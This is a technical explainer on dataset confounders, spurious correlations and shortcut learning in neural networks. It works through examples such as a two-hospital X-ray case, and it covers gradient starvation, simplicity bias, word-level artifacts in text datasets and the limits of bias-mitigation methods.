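# Confounders and dataset biases as hidden causes of model behaviour, and how analysis of the data exposes them

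## What a confounder in a dataset is

In machine learning, a confounder is a variable, often unrecorded, that affects both the inputs in a dataset and their labels, creating an unintended correlation between them. In the usual example, developers who want a program to recognise pneumonia gather chest X-rays from several hospitals and label each one "ill" or "well". They then train a model by adjusting its internal numbers step by step until its outputs match the labels as well as possible. The hospital is a confounder because each hospital leaves traces on its scans and has its own share of ill patients, so a model can match more labels by using those traces. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) cites a real classifier that had learned to identify the hospital and did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

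The same problem can also arise outside X-rays, wherever a model learns from examples that people collected for convenience, including the written answers and human ratings used to train chatbots.

### Terms

A cue is the visible or measurable trace that a confounder leaves in the input, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of a scan. A spurious correlation is an association between a cue and the label that holds in the dataset but is not part of the intended task. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that uses a spurious correlation. Dataset bias is a broader term for any systematic difference between a dataset and the task or population it represents, whether caused by collection, selection or labelling. A trained model relies on a cue if changing only that cue changes the model's output.

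The word "spurious" is misleading. In the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Miguel Hernán and James Robins trace it to an 1899 paper by Karl Pearson and object that the associations it describes are not fictitious. They do help to predict, but they don't mean what a reader would naturally take them to mean.

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) call a correlation spurious if it links the label to an input feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Their running example is a set of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The background is a spurious feature if the task is to judge the bird by its build, but it becomes the relevant feature, and build the spurious one, if the task is to judge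 the bird by its habitat. They also separate correlations by origin. The link between waterbirds and water is world-induced because it exists outside any dataset. If only the waterbird pictures happened to bear a photographer's signature, that link would be sampling-induced because it would result from how somebody put the dataset together.

"Confounder" has two meanings in the literature. Steinmann and colleagues observe that most machine-learning papers do not use it in the causal sense, and that some use it for the cue. They recommend calling the cue a "shortcut" and keeping "confounder" for the causal meaning. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, still use it for the cue, giving each image a "confounder label" that is 1 if an artefact such as a watermark is present and 0 if it is absent. In the causal sense, the watermark is a cue,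 and the confounder is whatever put watermarks on one class of picture more than on the other, perhaps the agency that supplied the pictures. The difference matters in practice because a developer who crops out the watermark removes only one cue, and the agency's pictures may contain others, such as their colour balance or file compression.

### Three sources of false association

Epidemiologists have worked on this problem for much longer than computer scientists, and they sort the ways a study can mislead about cause into three types. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists them as confounding, selection bias and measurement bias. Each has a typical causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each has a counterpart in datasets.

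In a diagram of confounding, one variable has arrows to two others. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) give the example of smoking in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*. Smoking leads people to carry matches and also causes lung cancer, so carrying matches is correlated with lung cancer although neither causes the other. For the X-rays, one arrow runs from the hospital to the marker on the scan and another from the hospital to the label. The second arrow represents whatever determines which patients a hospital gets, such as its catchment area or a specialised ward. Following the first arrow backwards and the second forwards leads from the marker to illness without passing through the lungs.

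Ill people may travel to the specialised hospital because they are ill. Causation then runs from illness to hospital to marker, so the hospital is a link in a chain rather than a common cause. The marker still predicts illness just as well. Steinmann and colleagues point out that shortcuts can arise from such chains too, so dealing with confounders does not necessarily remove every shortcut.

In a diagram of selection, the arrows run the opposite way from confounding, with two variables pointing into one that determines who enters the dataset. Hernán and colleagues take a gene variant and smoking, which are unrelated in the population but both cause heart disease. Among heart patients alone, the two become inversely related, because a patient who lacks the variant must have fallen ill for some other reason, and smoking is a likely one. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker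 and Glocker, 2019) applies this to images. Selection based on the image alone, or on the label alone, changes the mix of cases. When selection depends on both, it creates an association between image and label that does not exist in the population. The paper's example is the curation of benchmark datasets.

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 scans, half from ill patients and half from well ones, and half the scans in each group are blurred. Blur is therefore unrelated to illness. An archivist then keeps every scan of an ill patient because those are valuable, keeps every sharp scan because those are useful for teaching, and discards the 250 blurred scans of well patients. Every remaining blurred scan belongs to an ill patient, while the sharp scans are still split evenly between ill and well patients. A model trained on this archive would learn to treat blur as a strong sign of illness.

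The third source is labelling habits, which introduce the false link through the label itself. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical collection of chest X-rays from several places, in which a language model assigns the labels by reading the radiologists' reports. The model reads English better than Spanish, so patients in some places get the wrong label more often. In the diagram, one arrow runs from true disease to label, another from location through the language of the report to the label, and a third from location to the traces that the local scanner leaves on the image. Epidemiologists call such labelling errors differential, because the recorded value depends on something besides the true value.

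A confounder creates this kind of false link only if it affects the image as well as the label. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested this on eleven pairings of a medical dataset with a patient attribute such as age or sex. In each, they took one group of patients and relabelled a random quarter of its ill members as healthy. When a separate classifier had trouble identifying the group from the image, the false labels caused no significant loss of accuracy, apparently because the models applied what they had learned from the correctly labelled patients to everyone. When the group was easy to identify, accuracy fell for the mislabelled patients, and the easier the group was to identify, the more it fell.

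The three sources need different remedies, but it may not be possible to tell from the numbers in a dataset which one is present. Jones and colleagues argue that a harmful link and a legitimate one can produce the same data. For example, age predicts Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, and a doctor would want a model to use that link. Race, however, may predict the result of a skin biopsy only because some patients have worse access to a dermatologist. As a rough guide, they suggest imagining the place where the model will be used and asking whether the link would still hold there. Answering that requires knowledge of hospitals and patients that no statistic computed on the dataset can provide.

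### What a larger sample changes

More data removes none of the three. Hernán and colleagues note that two variables can also be associated by chance, but chance associations shrink as the sample grows, while those that come from the causal structure do not.

Surveys provide unusually exact numbers on this, because the truth sometimes becomes known. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three polls with official counts of how many American adults had received a first Covid vaccination. One poll, run through Facebook with about 250,000 answers a week, was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by postal address, was off by 4.2. The authors split the error of such an estimate into three factors:

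error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n the size of the sample, σ the spread of the quantity in the population, and ρ the correlation between having a value and ending up in the sample. In a proper random sample, ρ is close to zero. With about 255 million adults and 250,000 answers, the square root is about 32, so a ρ of only 0.01 is enough to produce the 17 points. According to the paper, the Facebook poll in April 2021 was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

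A larger dataset also makes the error harder to notice, because the margin of error shrinks around the wrong value. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives, for close elections, that if the share of the population sampled and the correlation ρ both stay fixed, the distance between estimate and truth, counted in standard errors, grows with the square root of n. A classifier estimates something more complicated than an average, but Geirhos and colleagues reach the same conclusion for image datasets, where increasing the size by orders of magnitude has not eliminated opportunities for shortcuts.

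Jones and colleagues allow one partial exception. If groups differ only in how common the disease is, the disparity may vanish with unlimited data or with targeted collection. A developer can do the latter by seeking out healthy patients from one hospital and ill patients from the other. Collecting more scans in the same way as before doesn't change the proportions.

### A worked example with two hospitals

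Suppose hospital A sends 500 scans, 400 of them from ill patients, and hospital B sends 500, of which 100 are from ill patients. Each scan has a marker showing which hospital it came from. Predicting illness for scans from A and health for scans from B is correct for 400 ill patients and 400 healthy ones, an accuracy of 80%. The odds of illness are 4 to 1 at A and 1 to 4 at B, so the odds ratio, the first divided by the second, is 16; a ratio of 1 would mean no association. Knowing the hospital gives 0.278 bits of information about the label, out of the 1 bit needed to determine it.

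The scans also contain a real sign of the disease, a shadow on the lung that appears in 75% of ill patients and 25% of well ones. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the shadow is equally common at both hospitals. Diagnosing patients by the shadow alone is 75% accurate.

The best way to combine the two is to add log-odds. The log-odds of illness is the natural logarithm of the chance of being ill divided by the chance of being well. It is positive when illness is more likely and negative when health is. Half of the 1,000 patients are ill, so the two chances are equal and the starting value is zero. An ill patient is four times as likely as a well one to come from A, so a marker from A adds ln 4, about 1.39, and a marker from B subtracts the same amount. The shadow is three times as common among the ill, so its presence adds ln 3, about 1.10, and its absence subtracts that. Adding these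 values is correct because hospital and shadow are independent once the diagnosis is fixed.

| Scan | Ill | Well | Log-odds of illness | Chance of illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, shadow | 300 | 25 | ln 4 + ln 3 = 2.48 | 92% |
| A, no shadow | 100 | 75 | ln 4 − ln 3 = 0.29 | 57% |
| B, shadow | 75 | 100 | −ln 4 + ln 3 = −0.29 | 43% |
| B, no shadow | 25 | 300 | −ln 4 − ln 3 = −2.48 | 8% |

Because ln 4 is larger than ln 3, the hospital marker always outweighs the shadow. The shadow changes the estimated chance of illness, but the model still labels every scan from A "ill" and every scan from B "well". No other rule based on these two features does better on this dataset. Even a perfect model would behave this way, which is why Jones and Glocker distinguish dataset bias from the errors of imperfect models. By their formal test, a dataset is unbiased if, once the disease features are known,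 the other features add nothing to the prediction of the label. This dataset fails the test because the shadow alone gives a 75% chance of illness, but adding the hospital marker changes that to 92% for A and 43% for B.

If the model is then used at a clinic that receives scans from both hospitals, and half the patients from each are ill, the accuracy of the hospital rule drops to 50%, no better than chance, while a rule based on the shadow is still right 75% of the time.

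The usual safeguard would not have revealed the problem. Developers normally set aside a random part of their data, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the part held out. If they hold out 200 of these 1,000 scans, the hospital rule will score about 80% and the shadow about 75%, so they will choose the hospital rule. This happens because the random split copies the 400-to-100 pattern into both parts. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that tests on data from the same source cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, and Delzer and Bender make the same criticism of the validation sets developers use to tune their models. A thousand times as many scans from the same two hospitals would narrow the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from roughly 12 to 22 down to 15.8 to 16.2, but developers would still choose the hospital rule.

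Measuring accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of diagnosis and hospital would have revealed the fault, if somebody had recorded the hospital. The hospital rule gets every ill patient from B and every well patient from A wrong, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the subgroup where it does worst, is zero. The shadow rule is 75% accurate in all four groups. In practice, though, people have to think of the hospital before they can split the data by it.

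### In the data, or in the model

The table shows that the pattern is in the data, but not whether a particular model uses it. If the developers had cropped the markers off before training, and the hospitals had left no other trace in the scans, the odds ratio between hospital and illness would still be 16, but the model could not rely on the pattern. To test whether a model trained on the uncropped scans uses the markers, one would paste B's marker over A's and check whether the output changes, as every decision would in the example.

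Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction", at an odds ratio of 2.86, in a large collection of sentence pairs. The task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They stress that the odds ratio alone does not show whether a model trained on the collection relies on the word. When they edited cues out of the sentences and measured the change in output, they found that one language model relied on cues for contradiction that another, trained on the same pairs, ignored. A checklist for surgical AI in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) likewise has one item for examining how labels are associated with metadata (each case's records of site, date or equipment) and another for altering suspected confounders to see whether the model's predictions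 change.

Data-level analysis addresses the first question. It includes any test run on the inputs, labels and metadata to learn what a model trained on them might pick up, from simple counts like those above to scores for how well an attribute predicts the label and how well it can be detected in the input. Researchers can do it before training the model, and they may use another model to help, for instance to sort a million texts by topic.

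Model-level explanation accounts for a trained model's behaviour using its outputs, its gradients (which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes) or its internal workings. Delzer and Bender describe the main families of these methods for images. Some score each pixel's contribution to a decision and display the scores as a heatmap. Others look for the smallest change to the picture that would reverse the decision. A heatmap that highlights the corner of an X-ray is good reason for suspicion, but you need to count diagnoses by hospital to explain why that corner helps the model predict the diagnosis.

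Most of the detection methods surveyed by Steinmann and colleagues need a model trained on the data, even if only a small auxiliary one. Steinmann and colleagues group the methods into four families. The first identifies which examples a model learns easily, assuming that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real task. The second alters the input and records the effect, the third makes explanations such as heatmaps easier for experts to inspect, and the fourth uses causal reasoning. The researchers sort remedies by whether a developer applies them while preparing the data, in the model itself, or once the model is in use.

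Several tools serve both kinds of analysis. A neural network turns an input, layer by layer, into long lists of numbers called activations. An embedding is one such list that summarizes a whole text or image, computed so that similar items get similar numbers. An analyst can group a dataset by its embeddings and check whether any group has an unusual share of one label. People can rarely name what a single activation means. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features out of many thousands, most of which people can try to name, such as "legal language" or "apology". Running an SAE on the activations of the model under study helps explain that model. An analyst can also use an SAE to describe a dataset, by feeding the data through some other model and recording which features are active.

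These instruments can also take shortcuts. One common instrument is the probe, a simple classifier used to detect a concept in a model's activations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely correlate with the concept.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, then turn it into an assistant by post-training. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, that dataset consists of example answers, and these can contain a confounder. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) deals with a hidden factor, such as a persona, that runs through all the examples of a task, so that the model may learn the persona along with the skill. The link counts as spurious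 because the persona and the skill were unrelated in the broad range of text on which the model first trained.

Post-training also uses preference data, in which someone has marked one of two answers to a prompt as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers use these pairs to train the assistant directly, or to train a reward model that scores answers during the assistant's further training. Here the label is whether an answer was chosen, and the confounder might be the person who wrote it. If the most careful writers on a project also like bulleted lists, the chosen answers will contain more lists, and a model may learn to produce lists instead of learning to be careful. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their search on one such collection, RewardBench2, and found readable patterns associated with the preferred answers. They applied only the steps that look for associations, so the results describe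 the data and don't show what a model trained on it would do.

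## Why training picks up a confounder: theory and planted tests

A pattern in the data becomes a shortcut only if training leads the model to use it. In the two-hospital example, the model relied on the marker because it was more accurate than the shadow on the lung. But because of how they learn, neural networks often rely on a marker even when the shadow is equally or more accurate. Most of the theory explaining this dates from 2018 to 2023. Researchers usually test it by planting a cue in a dataset, so that they know what the model should ignore. They have planted cues in drawings, number sequences, photographs of birds, skin images and post-training data.

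### How an easy cue starves a harder one

A classifier that sorts scans into "ill" and "well" gives each scan a score, positive for ill and negative for well. The margin, m, is the score counted in favour of the correct label, so an ill patient with a score of 3 and a well patient with a score of −3 both have a margin of 3. Training usually minimises the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy, which for one scan is

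loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

At each step, gradient descent moves the model's weights in the direction that lowers the total loss fastest. The pull of one scan on the weights is proportional to the slope of its loss, which has the size

1 − sigmoid(m), where sigmoid(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

This is the probability the model still gives the wrong label. It is 0.5 for an untrained model, where m = 0. At m = 3 it is about 0.047, so a scan the model already gets right with that margin affects the training update less than a tenth as much as it did at the start, whichever feature produced the margin.

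Suppose the marker and the shadow both match the diagnosis on every scan, but the marker is three times as strong because it is bright and always in the same corner. The marker has a value of +3 for ill patients and −3 for well ones, and the shadow has values of +1 and −1. A simple model multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results, starting with both weights at zero. Each training step raises the marker's weight three times as much as the shadow's. Because the marker's value is also three times as large, it supplies nine tenths of the margin, which is the model's score in favour of the correct diagnosis. When the margin reaches 3, the marker accounts for 2.7 of it and the shadow for 0.3, and learning has almost stopped for both. Longer training doesn't change these proportions. If the markers are reversed at a new clinic, the margin becomes −2.7 + 0.3 = −2.4 and the model gets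 every patient wrong. Without the marker, the same model would have kept learning until the shadow alone supplied the full margin of 3.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for a version of this effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues defined it formally: one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained model's response to the second. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy when two features differ in strength and occur in the same examples. The proof covers only two classes, two features and networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models. For other cases they relied on experiments.

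In the simplest experiment, a small network learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points with a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the points were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the crescents, the network stopped using the vertical position. Training it for longer, changing the optimiser and adding the usual safeguards against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

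They also used Colored MNIST, a set of artificially coloured handwritten digits, where the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so no model can score above 75% by shape. Colour matches the label for 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test. When they trained it on grey digits instead, it reached 73.0%, so it could learn the shapes. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which limits how much margin one feature can build up, raised the test score on coloured digits to 68.4%.

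The penalised network had still learned the colours. On coloured images with no digit in them, it was right 9.4% of the time, the same rate as the ordinary network. However, it was less confident about colour and had also learned the shapes, which determined its answer when both were present. This result depends on the authors having tuned the penalty with access to the test images, where the colours were reversed. Developers rarely have such access.

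The same method helped with a bias that nobody had planted. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, only 1,387 of the 162,000 training pictures show blond men. A network trained to recognise blond hair was 94.6% accurate overall but 40.4% accurate on blond men. A version of the penalty raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell by three points.

Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can be useful, because ignoring weaker features protects the model from overfitting if the strong feature remains reliable after training. They borrow a thought experiment about a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A pupil can get every answer right by following the arrows, and so has no reason to learn chess, even though the book contains all the games.

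### Simple features and available features

Gradient starvation explains why learning stops once one feature fits the data, but not which feature the network learns first. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) proposed that it is the simplest one. To test this, they defined a feature in their datasets as simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces can separate the classes. One piece is enough if one class lies above a threshold and the other below it, but four are needed if the classes alternate in five bands.

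They built examples out of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. One number had a single threshold, and the other 49 had five bands each. After training, they shuffled some of the numbers between examples to break their link with the label, and looked at how the output changed. Shuffling the simple number left the networks guessing. Shuffling all 49 banded numbers had no effect, and neither did shuffling all 249 in a larger version. When the researchers removed the simple number, the networks still reached 100%, so they were able to learn the banded ones.

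The result also held for pictures. In this test, each picture in one class had a handwritten zero stacked on a photograph of a car, and each picture in the other had a one stacked on a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks classified the pictures by the digits alone, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicles were the only cue.

In a further test, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature until it predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of the other features, now with seven bands, still predicted it perfectly. Six networks of different sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, and shuffling the noisy feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Relying on the simple feature therefore left them about five points below the accuracy they could have reached with the others. Searching over training settings,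 averaging several networks and training on deliberately perturbed inputs all failed to make them use the banded features. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that spurious features in real datasets tend to be the simple ones, and an artificial dataset can't settle that.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later defined features rigorously and established simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that the bias can do harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, just because one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

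In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties of a feature that earlier work had often conflated. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. To vary them independently, they generated examples from two hidden numbers and mixed these into 100-dimensional inputs, multiplying one number by a larger factor to make it more available. The intended feature always had a predictivity of 90%. They compared how much each network relied on the other feature, the shortcut, with how much a statistically optimal classifier would. On their scale, 0 means that the network relies on the shortcut as much as the optimal classifier does, and 1 is the maximum excess.

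When the two features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. For example, they preferred a feature that was 85% predictive to one that was 90% predictive when the first was amplified by a factor of 64. One such network scored 0.53 on the scale. Deeper networks were more biased. In a repeat of the test using pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the information, a standard image network favoured the larger shape.

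Linear models showed little of this bias, which may seem to contradict the example of the marker and the shadow. In that example, though, both features were perfect, so no mistake ever forced the model to revise its weights. When features make errors, as they did here, a linear model trained with logistic loss has one best set of weights, and rescaling the features doesn't alter its predictions. Networks with nonlinear layers have no such protection. For a simplified two-layer network, Hermann and colleagues derived the condition under which it is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2:

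a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

Here a is the amplification and μ is the distance of each class average from the dividing line, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 85% to μ = 1.04. By this formula, the model relies more on the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is 1.24 times that of the more predictive one. The derivation uses several approximations, so the exact number matters less than the multiplicative trade-off between availability and predictivity.

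The best-known planted test with photographs is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues made in 2020 by pasting birds onto land and water backgrounds. Hermann and colleagues drew training sets from it in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background agreed and fell on pictures where they disagreed. This gap was much wider than it would be for an optimal classifier, which hardly needs the background when the bird is 99% reliable. Enlarging the bird, cutting out patches of background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on the conflicting pictures. These changes made the background harder to use without changing how well it predicted the label.

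For medical images, Jones and Glocker measured something close to availability. They trained classifiers to recognise a patient's group from the image and scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A score of 0.5 is guessing. Sex scored 0.64 in photographs of the retina and up to 0.99 in chest X-rays, and race scored about 0.94 in chest X-rays. They explain why this matters by splitting the prediction into parts:

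p(disease | image) = Σ p(disease | image, group) × p(group | image)

The sum runs over the groups. If the image reveals the group, the last factor is close to 1 for that group and 0 for the rest, and the model can apply a separate rule to each. If it doesn't, the model has to apply the same average rule to all of them. This is why the false labels did damage only where the group was easy to recognise.

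Availability alone is an imperfect sign that a model will learn a shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the availability it measured rose with the correlation between cue and label, so availability and correlation are harder to separate in practice than in Hermann's design. On Waterbirds, it also found that class imbalance acted as a second shortcut, since most of the training pictures were of landbirds. When several shortcuts are present, the measure can miss any that the model learns late.

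### When a single word predicts the label

Possible cues are easier to list in text, because every word is one. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a strict rule for deciding which of them are spurious. They argue that in a dataset meant to test understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. If there are two labels, each should be equally likely whichever word you pick. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems, and any word that breaks it an artifact. Their reason is that the meaning of a sentence comes from how its words combine. "Amazing" can appear in praise, in sarcasm or after "not", so a competent reader would never judge a review by that word alone. They accept that "amazing" really is more common in favourable reviews, and that a program built only to sort reviews should use it.

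The rule leads to a simple test. Suppose that a word appears n times, that a share p̂ of these appearances comes with a particular label, and that the share would be p₀ if the word carried no information. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

counts how many standard errors separate the two shares. Gardner and colleagues applied this to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction), so p₀ is one third. The collection has a vocabulary of 28,000 words, and testing each at the usual 1% level would produce about 280 false alarms. They therefore divided the 1% by 28,000, which requires a z of about 5. Four invented words show how the test behaves:

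| Appearances | Share with one label | z | Artifact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 3.8 | no |
| 900 | 40% | 4.2 | no |
| 9,000 | 40% | 13.4 | yes |
| 100,000 | 35% | 11.2 | yes |

Earlier studies had ranked words by the share alone, which would put the first word at the top and the last at the bottom. The z-statistic identifies many common words with slight leanings, such as "for" and "to" for neutral pairs and "there" for entailment. A high value means a leaning is very unlikely to be chance, but the leaning can still be tiny. Somebody who saw only the fourth word would guess the label correctly 35% of the time instead of 33%.

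To test whether models pick up such leanings, the authors gave trained classifiers one-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, the model's probability for the label was higher on the high-z words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2.2 points. One-word inputs are unlike the sentence pairs in these datasets, and the authors admit that the model may treat the same words differently in context.

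They also modelled how people create artifacts. Imagine that an annotator draws examples from a perfectly balanced source but, whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative one, rejects it with probability r and draws again. All the positive examples with the word survive and a fraction 1 − r of the negative ones, so the share of positive labels among examples with the word becomes

p = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

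With r = 0 the share is 50%, with r = 0.5 it is 67%, and with r = 1 it is 100%. Even an annotator who rejects one in ten produces a share of 52.6%, which will typically cross a threshold of z = 5 after about 9,000 appearances. A larger dataset collected in the same way therefore contains more detectable artifacts, although each word's leaning stays the same. Adding annotators helps only if their habits differ, and annotators who all read the same instructions are likely to share some habits.

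According to one analysis, rewriting examples by hand can remove artifacts, but only if the label changes in about half of the edits. In a set of edited yes-or-no questions, the label changed about 43% of the time for the typical word, and almost all the artifacts disappeared. In a set of film reviews, the editors reversed the verdict every time, and individual words were still as strongly associated with one verdict as before.

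This rule requires that a word by itself give no information about the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) contrasts it with counterfactual invariance, which requires that replacing the word leave the label unchanged. A word can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

Suppose that of 100 restaurant reviews, 40 praise pizza, 10 criticise pizza, 10 praise sushi and 40 criticise sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, since 80% of the reviews containing it are positive. But changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the review positive. This is an ordinary spurious correlation, and it may disappear in a city with different tastes.

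Suppose a dataset has 100 reviews, divided equally between "is delicious", "isn't delicious", "is disappointing" and "isn't disappointing". Half of the reviews with "delicious" are positive, and so are half of those with "isn't". Neither word alone predicts the label, so the dataset passes Gardner and colleagues' test. Yet replacing "delicious" with "disappointing", or removing the negation, reverses the label every time. In real reviews, "amazing" does help predict the label, and replacing it with "greasy" usually changes the label too, so a model would be wrong to ignore it.

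The z-statistic measures only the first demand. Eisenstein shows that even in his toy grammar, every word is uninformative only if topics, verdicts and negations are perfectly balanced, which hardly ever happens in real text. Almost every word will therefore look suspicious in a large enough dataset, so someone who knows the task has to decide which links matter. They can do this without a complete theory of language if they know, for instance, that actors' names should not affect whether a film review is positive.

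*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) had already described how to turn such knowledge into tests. An invariance test changes something that should not matter and checks that the prediction stays the same, while a sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the prediction. Some words fit even this scheme poorly. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that the label really does depend on many spurious features in language, and that neither of Eisenstein's two demands holds for them. "Not" is a plausible example, because a model must take it into account to recognise a contradiction but should not label every sentence pair containing it a contradiction.

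### Two stories behind the same data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) provides a mathematical counterpart to Eisenstein's appeal to knowledge of the task. It proves that inputs and labels alone cannot identify the spurious feature, however many examples there are. Its example is a version of the coloured digits with two shapes and two colours. Shape matches the label in 75% of the images and colour in 85%. Both match in 63.75%, only colour in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25% and neither in 3.75%.

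At least two histories could have produced these numbers. In the first, the shape determines the label, with some errors, and somebody then coloured the digits to match the label more or less often. In the second, the colour determines the label and the shape merely follows it. In both, half of the images came from each of two sources, and the habits of the sources differed:

| | Shape matches, first history | Colour matches, first history | Shape matches, second history | Colour matches, second history |
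|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Source 2 | 75% | 90% | 70% | 85% |
| Both together | 75% | 85% | 75% | 85% |

The bottom row and the frequency of every combination of shape, colour and label are the same for both histories, so nobody could tell from the pooled images alone which history was true. Knowing the source of each image makes the answer easy to see, because the feature that determines the label has the same accuracy in both sources.

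Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested each model on new images in which the spurious feature was wrong 90% of the time. EIIL, a method designed to reconstruct the sources from an ordinary model's mistakes, scored 67.2% when shape was the real feature and 17.8% when colour was. Ordinary training showed the opposite pattern, scoring 14.5% for shape and 80.1% for colour. A method given the true sources scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

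The theorem extends this to data from any process of the kind Lin and colleagues study: another process always exists with the same joint distribution but different spurious features. A method that appears to find shortcuts without further information therefore relies on an assumption. Often it assumes that the shortcut is the feature a model learns most easily, as in the first family of detection methods described by Steinmann and colleagues. The work on simplicity bias gives some reason to believe this, but in the second history the easy feature, colour, is the right one. Lin and colleagues instead recommend using additional variables, such as the time or place at which each example was recorded, and derive the conditions under which these suffice.

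Jones and Glocker draw a similar conclusion about fairness. Every method for reducing bias, and every metric for measuring it, relies on assumptions about the causes behind the dataset, including an ethical judgement about which links a model may use. They also examine a popular remedy, training a model so that its internal representation contains no information about a patient's group. They prove that if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, removing information that the model would otherwise have used reduces its predictive power. On such a benchmark, the remedy will therefore look useless or harmful, even when it would have helped at another hospital.

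### Removing one planted cue can leave another

Developers who know about a cue can train a model against it. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested what the model learns instead. They built six tasks, three with sequences of numbers and three with English sentences, and planted two independent cues in each. The first was a word or number associated with a label, and the second was an overlap between the two halves of the input, such as the same opening phrase. They then treated the first cue as known and the second as a bias that nobody had noticed.

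They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, using three standard methods for removing a known bias. The simplest, reweighting, gives each example a weight of 1 − p, where p is the probability that a model using only the known cue would assign to the correct label, so examples that the cue solves count for little. This resembles deliberate gradient starvation, except that the examples that still count are those on which the known cue fails, and the overlap still works on many of these.

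Dependence on a cue was measured as the probability that the model's answer agrees with it, where 0.5 means no influence. When the task was to tell synonyms from antonyms, reweighting reduced dependence on the known word from 0.90 to 0.49 but increased dependence on the overlap from 0.75 to almost 1.00. Accuracy on examples without either cue barely changed, from 67.6% to 67.1%. Reweighting increased dependence on the overlap in all six tasks, as did a second method that trains the model alongside a biased one. The third method, which makes the model less confident on biased examples, increased it in three tasks and reduced it slightly in the others, but was less effective at reducing dependence on the known cue. A developer who checked only the known cue would have considered most of these runs a success.

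In 2026, Delzer and Bender ran a broader comparison of remedies for images, under conditions closer to those in a hospital. They kept the datasets small, made the planted correlation very strong, and left it in the validation data used for choosing settings. In one test, a model had to recognise smiling faces in CelebA photographs with a corner watermark that was usually bolder when the person was smiling. Heatmaps showed that some decisions depended on the watermark and not at all on the mouth.

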